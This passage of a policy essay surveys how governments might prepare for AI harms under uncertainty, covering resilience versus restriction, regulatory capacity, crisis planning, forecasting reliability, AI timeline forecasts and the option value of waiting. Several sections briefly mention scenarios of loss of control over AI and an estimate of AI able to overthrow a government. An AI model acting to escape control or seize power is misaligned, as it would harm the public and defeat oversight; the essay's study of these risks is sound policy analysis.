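Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on everything except the spread of AI and its oversight. Open models would help defenders and limit the power of a few companies, but they would also make a dangerously capable system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. Being ready to change course helps less with open models than elsewhere, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it.

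### Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of their account of AI's economic effects but not their view of its dangers. Thompson argued that AI develops abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on selling some products. In a reply, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

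1. It restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, without clear evidence that the harm will happen.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order.

An intervention does not need all three marks to count, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. An emergency order that stops a company from releasing a model because criminals might use it has all three, while paying hospitals to fix their software has none.

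Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restricting access to AI would work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to get, and AI has no such bottleneck. They estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of the ones anyone can get. They accept that a short delay can help defenders prepare.

The value of the delay depends on whether defenders use it to fix their systems. Suppose the fixes take a year, and until they are finished, attackers with a new model could do $2 billion of damage a month, or $24 billion in total. Keeping the model from attackers for six months cuts the total to $12 billion if defenders start work at once. If they wait until the attacks begin, the damage is still $24 billion but starts six months later.

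Their main precedent is cybersecurity. The internet made new kinds of attack possible, including worms that spread by themselves and did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Some of the testing tools find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

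Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and government help might have reduced the damage. They also list schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies as poorly defended today. So the precedent is good evidence that societies can absorb a dangerous technology without banning it, but it also suggests they do better if they prepare early.

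Governments have done little of this work. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated a long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on dangers such as pandemics. A year later they called the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They attributed this to resilience needing money from a legislature and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

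This admission weakens their case more than they acknowledge. Suppose a resilience programme would prevent half of a $100 billion loss, but the government has only a 20% chance of carrying it out properly. On average, the programme prevents $10 billion of the loss. A restriction that would prevent only a fifth of the loss, but has a 90% chance of being carried out properly, prevents $18 billion on average. The restriction might still be the worse choice, because people also lose the technology's benefits, but the comparison should use the programme a government is likely to deliver.

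There are some signs of growing official interest. In September 2026, the British minister for AI urged governments to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026). In December, three researchers published a short guide for policymakers with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide proposes three aims for governments that can't predict how likely or severe a harm will be: reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads, and keeping the capacity to adapt (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé). For a power company, this could mean replacing outdated software, separating its networks so that an attack on one does not reach the others, and keeping engineers who can respond to a new kind of attack.

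### Preparing to regulate

Resilience protects the systems that a technology might harm. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare in a different way, by becoming able to regulate the technology itself. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI. They would have governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate it competently if that becomes necessary. They make four assumptions:

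1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A transformative technology with important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight will take years.

An earlier draft listed a fifth premise, that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. The argument is stronger without it because pessimists can accept all the remaining premises.

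If a government needs five years to hire experts and set up secure ways to handle companies' secrets, but gets only three years' warning of a dangerous technology, it will be unprepared for two years. Winter and Bullock think a government in this position is likely to regulate too harshly or to regulate the wrong things. Their reply to people who would leave AI to the market is that hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, so if AI ever becomes comparably important to national security, the government will step in whether or not it is prepared.

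Winter and Bullock are just as critical of detailed rules made in advance. California's bill SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Had the bill become law, the legislature would have needed to pass another bill to change the figure. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update such definitions.

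Their other measures include:

- requiring developers to report sensitive information to a government office and publish the rest
- protecting employees who report a serious danger, even if their company has broken no law
- paying for government testing of advanced models and encouraging independent testers
- writing voluntary security standards to prevent the theft of models
- hiring more experts, and keeping a reserve of private specialists to call on in an emergency

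The whistleblower rule would fill a gap. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model like that to the public without warning, even though doing so might have caused a lot of damage.

"Radical" refers to how much they would spend. They think governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount, because even a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost many times over. But the expected value also depends on how much a measure would help. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a recoverable $1 trillion loss, and a measure has a 5% chance of reducing that loss by 1%. The measure is worth $50 million, which could pay for a good team of experts but doesn't justify almost unlimited spending. Only much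 larger stakes, such as a catastrophe or a permanent change in who holds power, could justify that.

The measures also suit some harms better than others. Preparing to regulate dangerous models does not by itself prepare a state for mass unemployment. Model tests and whistleblowers might reveal that an AI system can hack into power stations, but they would reveal much less about how many accountants will lose their jobs. A government would have to learn that from employers and employment statistics.

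### What a government would need in a crisis

Reporting rules and expert teams are of little use if nobody can act on the information they provide. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to work out what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the highest-ranked. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms.

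Their method starts with scenarios chosen for maximum variety rather than likelihood. The scenarios cover loss of control over AI, dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, and range from national harm to human extinction. The researchers then take a list of government capabilities, such as shutting down a model or coordinating with other countries, and ask the same questions about each one in each scenario. Would it be useful? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? How much would it help, and what side effects would it have?

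A government can apply different decision rules to the answers. It might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or only those that would stop a crisis outright. In a trial, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. When only stopping a crisis outright counted, mobilising institutions dropped almost to the bottom and containing a deployed AI system came first.

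If this pattern holds, governments could agree on some preparations without agreeing on the probabilities or on how cautious to be. They could start cheaply by deciding now which agency would lead in each kind of crisis. But the trial covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one, so the rankings illustrate the method more than they guide policy.

The trial also suggested that partial preparation may achieve little. Mengesha and colleagues judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities, and that some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of them at once. If each of those 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 28% of the time. If the government had built only 11, its response to those scenarios would fail. Spending is therefore harder to judge one item at a time, because the last capability may be worth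 more than all the earlier ones.

### Reports, tests and the use of new powers

Supporters of resilience and supporters of regulatory capacity both accept early preparation and reject most early restriction. They agree that developers should report incidents and that whistleblowers need protection. They disagree about how much companies should have to report, what should happen after a test, and whether governments will misuse the capacity they build.

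Reporting can require very little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. The companies asked for changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. The longer list from Casper and colleagues would burden companies more, because external risk assessments take time and give outsiders access to valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily.

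The European Union has required some reporting by law since August 2026, and California has since January. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws rely on the people who receive the reports being able to find the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage. For now, the lack of such people may be a bigger problem than the amount of paperwork.

Testing is more contentious because it can be either preparation or restriction. If the government only learns from the results, the company stays free to release the model, but a test that the model has to pass works as a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan see voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time, but they oppose licensing. ITIF objects to any rule that makes companies ask permission first. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), however, calls for mandatory government testing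 of the most advanced models before release. A compromise that would restrict companies only slightly is to make the test mandatory but let the company release the model whatever the result, after a fixed period for warning the people most at risk.

The hardest dispute is about what governments will do with new capacity. Winter and Bullock consider the worry that regulators who gain it will find too many reasons to use it. They answer that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that information and expertise are harder to abuse than emergency powers, which they chose not to recommend expanding. In a later article, Bullock (2026) concedes that nobody can promise the new powers will never be abused. Casper and colleagues add that if reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because people found the information persuasive, and that democratic government should work this way.

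History gives some support to both sides. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the American government restricted encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption. But after terrorists began using dynamite, the government expanded its surveillance powers.

The danger of needless regulation would have to be fairly large to outweigh the benefits of preparing. Suppose a $2 billion agency would save $10 billion on average by improving the response to a recoverable harm, but might lead to a needless rule that costs $50 billion. The agency is worth having unless it raises the chance of that rule by more than 16 percentage points. The agency could even lower that chance if better-informed officials panic less.

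Capacity can also go unused when it is needed. Mengesha and colleagues note that governments often disagree about where a threshold for action lies or whether events have crossed it, as they have in climate negotiations. A law could reduce both dangers by stating in advance what evidence would activate a power, who would judge that evidence, and when the power would expire. Legislators would have to agree on what counts as enough evidence, but that is probably easier before anyone knows which companies the law will affect.

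## Whether the probabilities are good enough to act on

To compare the cost of preparing with the expected loss, a government needs some idea of how likely the harm is. Critics doubt that anyone can estimate this for a technology that does not exist yet. Their best-known argument is about human extinction caused by AI, and it is weaker for harms from which society could recover.

### The case against the numbers

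Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, a theory, or their own judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. No such set of past cases (a *reference class*) exists for extinction caused by AI. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

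Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. The risk from AI, however, depends on future inventions and on how governments behave, and there is no tested theory of either.

That leaves judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these chances that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

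| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The highest and lowest figures here differ by a factor of at least 100, and few people changed their minds during the tournament.

We can learn very little from forecasters' records about how well they judge rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the other was better, and under another it would take about a trillion. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to guess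 high.

Overestimates are much easier to detect when the harm is fairly likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events that really have a 10% chance. About 10 will happen, and the chance of seeing so few events would be less than 1% if 20% were right. Recoverable harms also have better reference classes. Machines have replaced workers before, and criminals attack computer systems every day, though a transformative technology may not follow the old pattern.

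Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They think people can usefully forecast AI's abilities and its economic effects, and that the forecasts need less justification when the policy is to prepare for economic disruption. They oppose using extinction probabilities to justify restricting AI, but they say such restrictions would probably make extinction more likely. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument, and it is hard to see how they can be confident about a policy's effect on a risk that nobody can estimate.

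### Deciding with bounds alone

Sunstein shows that a government can sometimes decide without a probability if it can put limits on the costs and benefits. Suppose a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits. Even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits fall, the government should adopt the rule, because the lowest possible benefit exceeds the cost. The same reasoning can count against restriction. If a technology would do $500 million of harm and bring between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits, banning it would be a mistake.

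Bounds on a probability work the same way. The earlier $2 billion programme, which would save $100 billion if the harm came, breaks even if the probability of harm is 2%. The government should fund it if all reasonable estimates are between 3% and 30%, even if experts still disagree within that range, and should not fund it if they are all between 0.1% and 1%.

When the range includes the break-even point, the method can't determine whether to act. A government facing estimates from 1% to 10% could start with a smaller programme. If the first $200 million would save $40 billion, that part breaks even at a probability of 0.5%, so it is worth funding at any probability in the range. The government would need another rule, such as Stewart's two-step procedure, to decide on the remaining $1.8 billion.

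The method fails completely when the bounds are too wide. In one of Sunstein's examples, a technology would bring $900 million in benefits but might cause any of a wide range of exceptionally serious harms, and nobody can assign probabilities to them. In another, the costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion.

An old suggestion for such cases is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein considers this arbitrary. The probabilities also depend on how we list the possibilities. If the list is "harm" and "no harm", harm gets 50%. If we split harm into "job losses", "cyberattacks" and "both", harm gets 75%, even though we have no new evidence.

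Averaging the experts' estimates avoids this problem, but the highest estimates largely determine the average. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and warns that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. Suppose four equally credible models put the chance of a harm at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The average, about 2.8%, is high enough to justify the $2 billion programme, but three of the four models give a chance too low to justify it. Someone who maximises expected value should still use the average, because the programme would be worth a great deal if the 10% model were right. They should also be willing to pay a lot to find out which model is right, but they might not realise this if an adviser gave them only the average.

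### Who has to prove what

Many people think a claim as wild as a forecast of transformative AI needs very strong evidence. In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to make this reaction precise. When a claim seems too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it improbable. For example, a huge number of founders say their start-up will be the next Google, and nearly all of them will be wrong. This gives us a starting probability, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to get from there to the claim.

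One starting point for estimating the chance of success in AI is how long people have been trying. Suppose they make one attempt a year and have failed for *N* years. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m* / (*N* + *m* + 1). AI research began in about 1956, so in 2021 *N* was 65, and the chance of success by 2036 was 15/81, or about 19%. If people had been trying for 5,000 years, it would have been 0.3%. A longer report that Karnofsky cites extends this kind of reasoning and reaches a best guess of 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

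Karnofsky's own figure was "more than 10%", so the detailed evidence about AI had only a small gap to close. But an objection from economics gave him some pause. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and this made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. (As he disclosed, Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, had produced most of the reports he relied on.)

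Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom because of a high estimate. This is compatible with Karnofsky's view, which is about what to believe. A person could accept 10% as a reasonable estimate, fund research because of it, and still think the estimate is too weakly supported to justify a ban.

### How small a risk can be ignored

Governments can't investigate every conceivable danger, so they need a way to decide which ones to ignore. Phillips-Robins argues that the probability cut-off has to vary with the danger. A $20 million plan that would cut a $1 trillion loss by 1% breaks even if the loss has a 0.2% chance of happening. If the loss were $10 billion, the chance would have to be 20%. A government can reasonably ignore a risk when even the cheapest useful response would not break even.

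Few people have good intuitions about probabilities this small. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom from AI at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic.

A more basic objection is that a threshold is no use if we can't tell which side of it a risk is on. McClelland (2026) raises this objection in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, about AI systems that might be able to suffer. The philosopher Jonathan Birch recommends precautions when the chance that a system can suffer would be "irresponsible to ignore". But researchers disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness and whether the signs apply to machines, so any estimate has a large margin of error. A stricter rule, against building any AI whose consciousness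 is uncertain, has the same problem. Some people are confident that current language models are not conscious and others are unsure, so they can't agree on which systems the rule covers.

This objection matters less when preparation is cheap. Near the break-even point, acting and not acting have almost the same expected value, so choosing wrongly costs little. If the chance of harm is really 1.5%, a government that funds the $2 billion programme loses $0.5 billion on average. Larger errors are more serious, but wrongly refusing the programme can lose more than wrongly funding it. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, funding the programme wastes at most $2 billion, while refusing it could give up as much as $8 billion. With a ban that costs $50 billion a year, a mistake in either direction could be very expensive.

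McClelland suggests replacing the hard question of whether an AI is conscious with one that researchers can make progress on, which is whether it has any states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. If it has none, it can't suffer. In the same way, we know that sharks don't experience colour, whether or not they are conscious, because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. This approach could also help with recoverable harms. Nobody knows whether AI will cause mass unemployment among accountants, but researchers can test whether it does accountants' work as well and as cheaply as they do. If it doesn't, employers have little reason to replace accountants with AI.

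### Giving weight to possibilities nobody has listed

Probabilities have to add up to 100% over a list of possible states of the world, which assumes that the list is complete. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose a way to relax this assumption. In standard decision theory, a state is either on the list or not. They instead give each state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs there. These numbers don't have to add up to a fixed total, so we can raise one without lowering the others. The paper also adds a *residual state* for everything nobody has thought of.

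One of their rules multiplies each outcome's value by its state's membership and adds the results. This is equivalent to expected value when the list is finite and there is no residual state. Another, membership-weighted minimax regret, multiplies each regret by its state's membership and chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. They reject a weighted version of maximin because it can make an impossible state the worst case. If every outcome has a positive value, a state with zero membership scores zero under every option, so all the options tie.

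Hansson's example of the dying lake shows how weighted minimax regret works. Adding iron has a regret of 5 if either the second or the third scientific opinion is right, and doing nothing has a regret of 7 if the first is right. With full membership for all three opinions, we add the iron, as before. If the first opinion seems less credible and we lower its membership to 0.6, the weighted regret of doing nothing falls to 4.2, and we leave the lake alone. The choice changes when the first opinion's membership falls below about 0.71.

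Now suppose the iron might also affect the lake in a way no scientist has considered. We might still be able to set a limit on how bad the effect could be. Say that in this residual state, adding iron would be no better than doing nothing and could be up to 20 worse. If the three opinions have full membership and the residual state has a membership of 0.4, the iron's largest weighted regret is 0.4 × 20 = 8. This is more than the 7 for doing nothing, so we don't add the iron. With a membership of 0.3, it would be 6, and we would add it.

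Dominitz and Manski treat the precautionary principle as a special case of this. It applies when people understand one option well, another could bring bad surprises, and those surprises outweigh the known advantages. Their version makes it clearer than most do that the principle's defenders have to believe the surprises would be worse under one option than the other. If doing nothing could bring equally bad surprises, the residual state gives no reason for caution about the iron.

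A study of American monetary policy from 1960 onwards illustrates why the residual state might be needed. The economists modelled the central bank as weighing three theories of inflation. Two of these theories did not exist in 1959, but the method needed a starting probability for each, so the economists gave them 1%. A central banker in 1959 could at most have suspected that all the available theories were wrong.

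The proposal still requires someone to use judgement in choosing the memberships and the limits on the damage, and Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to give the residual state a number. They plan to study whether real decision-makers find the idea useful. The residual state seems to be a reason to prepare with measures that would help with many kinds of harm, such as spare hospital capacity, because nobody can design a specific defence against something they have not thought of.

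### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of transformative AI can change a lot within ten years, and they are hard to score because most of their dates are still in the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. It also shows that, in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year. In 2023, the median was 2047.

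In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance by 2043 at 0.4%. They listed ten things that would all have to happen, estimated the chance of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied the estimates. For instance, they gave 60% to inventing the necessary algorithms, 16% to getting the running cost below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person, and 70% to avoiding disruption by war.

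Part of the gap comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition, which required AI to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work by robots, at human cost or less. Their method of multiplying ten probabilities also contributes. They warned that this is "almost fated to produce low odds", though they thought they had avoided the usual mistakes. Even with an 80% chance for each step, the total would be only 11%.

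Other forecasters expected AI much sooner. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their scenario, *AI 2027*, in the year they then thought most likely for human-level AI, although their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.

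Their forecasts then moved earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in about three months Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt "somewhat more confident".

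In November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

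*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a debate from that month in which the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil disagreed with Kokotajlo about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development without more computing power or data. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to make this likely within three years. The technologist Ramez Naam had also argued in September that such an "intelligence explosion" was not imminent.

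| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI by 2036 | 10% or more |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | AI that can automate scientific and technological progress by 2036 | More than 10% |
| 2023 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI that does nearly all human work at human cost or less by 2043 | 0.4% |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
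| November 2026 | Erdil | Runaway improvement in AI within three years | 10–20% |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% |

The forecasts in the table are for different things, so they don't form a single trend. But AI progress since early 2025 has mostly been faster than the slower forecasters predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. This counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone using the extinction estimates should prefer those of the superforecasters to those of the AI experts, but it doesn't show that the experts are also better at estimating the chance of extinction.

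### Acting while the forecasts move

Rough probabilities can be good enough for some decisions but not for others. Suppose again that transformative AI has a one in five chance of causing the $1 trillion loss. In 2023 a government could find credible estimates of 0.4% and 10% for the chance that it would arrive. The $2 billion programme would just break even at 10%, but at 0.4% its expected benefit would be only $80 million, so the case for funding it depended on which estimate the government used.

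The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo hardly matters for this programme. The programme breaks even at 10%, Erdil's lowest figure, and is worth $10 billion at 50%. Erdil's figure also covers only three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040, well within a generation. Patel reports that both agreed society needs a proper plan in either case.

The date still matters for choosing what to prepare. A training system that takes ten years to build would be ready by Erdil's median date but not by Kokotajlo's. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, as military planners do, and deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan, such as AI taking over more than half of AI research. They think workforce policy can respond to job losses as they appear, while security measures should respond to what AI systems can do.

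The surprise in November is also a reason to use wider ranges than forecasters give. A result with less than a 4% chance could be bad luck, but it came three months after the same forecasters had become more confident. Their new forecast could be wrong too, since METR's estimate was the biggest influence on it. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites the same estimate and moved from expecting superintelligence in "the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030. Because both forecasts draw on that estimate, we should not count them as independent evidence.

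### Arrival and harm

All the forecasts in the table are about when AI will be able to do something, but the chance of harm also depends on what people then do with it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives separate figures for capability and harm. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports his estimate of a 50% chance that things end disastrously if companies go ahead as fast as they can. We can't multiply the two figures to get the chance of disaster within a year, because the second is not limited to one year.

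Job losses could come long after the technology that causes them. In the survey that gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) takes the possibility of AI improving itself seriously but argues that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If so, a forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 does not imply mass unemployment in 2028, and governments may have longer to prepare for job losses than forecasts of AI capabilities suggest.

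Some harms could also come before transformative AI, or without it. Criminals could launch a wave of cyberattacks with a model that is good at finding software flaws but mediocre at everything else. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on whether one is near. Smith is probably right about recoverable harms, and a government that prepared only for transformative AI could miss them.

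Even a reliable forecast of harm would not show how much preparation would help. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but the deflection would still be necessary. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions. For example, a labour ministry could ask how likely mass unemployment is by 2035 if the ministry builds a retraining system now, and if it does not.

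## Whether waiting teaches enough to be worth the delay

A government that doubts its probability estimates can wait for better ones. It might delay the technology's release or use, or it might let people use the technology and delay its own response. Either way, it is betting that it will learn something useful in the meantime and still be able to act on it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the problem of timing a response the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence of their effects on society takes time to collect. If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is worst for the risks we understand least. By the end of 2025, there was solid evidence that AI-generated media caused harm, though society can recover from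 that harm. Researchers had mostly laboratory studies, models and theory about dangers that depend on future abilities, and some of those dangers could be catastrophic.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem in 1980, now known as the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", according to a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build it into the economy, which also makes it hard to remove.

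Collingridge thought governments could do better than guess, and should favour decisions that let people discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument.

### What a delay is worth

Economists can put a value on waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered wild land that someone might develop. Nobody can restore the wilderness once it is developed, but people may later learn how much it is worth to them. Leaving the land alone for now keeps both choices open, which has value even for someone who cares only about the average outcome. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

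The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Say it brings a benefit of 10 this year. Next year it will either bring another 10 or, with probability 0.2, do harm of 60. Society could recover from the harm, but once people adopt the technology they can't give it up. Adopting it now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6.

If researchers can find out for free by next year whether the technology is harmful, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because people will adopt it only if it is safe. So people should wait, even though adopting now has a positive expected value.

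A government that ignored learning would undervalue waiting. It would calculate that adopting next year is worth 8 − 12 = −4, so it would never adopt after waiting and would value the wait at 0. It would overlook the *quasi-option value* of 8, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

The answer changes if only use can reveal the harm, because people then learn nothing by waiting. Waiting is worth 0 and adopting is worth 6, so adopting is better. If people can also withdraw the technology as soon as they discover the harm, adopting is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18.

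| What reveals the harm | Can people withdraw? | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research during the wait | No | 6 | 8 |
| Only use | No | 6 | 0 |
| Research or use | Yes | 18 | 8 with research, 0 without |

Preparation that makes withdrawal possible is therefore worth a lot. If research can reveal the harm, this preparation raises the value of the best choice from 8 to 18, a gain of 10. If only use can reveal the harm, it raises the value from 6 to 18, a gain of 12. A government can therefore know that the preparation is worth at least 10 without knowing whether research can reveal the harm.

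These figures hold only if the warning comes before any damage and withdrawal is complete. If a third of the harm happened before people could withdraw, adopting would be worth 14 instead of 18, and the preparation would be worth 6 or 8. The preparation would still be worth something if two thirds of the harm came first.

### Waiting to prepare

The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A government that builds a training system can't get its money back if the harm never comes, so option value can also be a reason to delay preparation.

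The programme from earlier sections costs $2 billion and saves $100 billion if a harm with a 10% chance occurs. Starting now is worth a net $8 billion on average. If the government could first learn for free whether the harm was coming, it would pay the $2 billion only when necessary, but a late start would probably save less. Waiting is better only if the late programme would save more than $82 billion.

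If the programme cost $9 billion, starting now would be worth only $1 billion. Waiting would then be better even if the late programme saved $20 billion. So a government should usually start cheap preparation early but can often leave expensive preparation until it knows more, unless a late start would achieve almost nothing.

### Preventing more because science will improve

Arrow and Fisher's argument depends on something being irreversible. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether the prospect of better knowledge could justify more prevention today even without irreversibility. They compared two societies that face the same risk and currently hold the same beliefs about it, but only one expects scientists to learn more. If that society should take more preventive action now, the result would support a precautionary principle like the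 one in the Rio Declaration.

In their model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic. The damage comes later and depends on total exposure, as it does with asbestos or carbon dioxide. Prevention means consuming less now, so the result concerns restriction rather than preparation.

The prospect of learning more about a danger has two opposite effects on how much people should consume now. People who will know more can adjust their later consumption to the danger, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back. But they will also take bigger risks after good news, which makes their future more variable, and cautious people respond to that by consuming less now to keep more in reserve.

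The balance depends on two properties of the function *v*, which gives people's utility from later consumption. *Risk aversion* is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, and measures how much people dislike risk. *Prudence* is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, and measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. Better information justifies more prevention now only if

*P* ≥ 2*A*,

that is, if prudence is at least twice risk aversion.

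Economists often use a utility function with a single parameter, γ, which gives *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c* at consumption *c*. The condition then becomes γ ≤ 1, and better information makes no difference when γ is exactly 1. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much if γ is 1, and four times as much if γ is 2.

Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and it would have to be about 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. If γ is above 1, expecting better science is a reason to prevent *less* today in this model.

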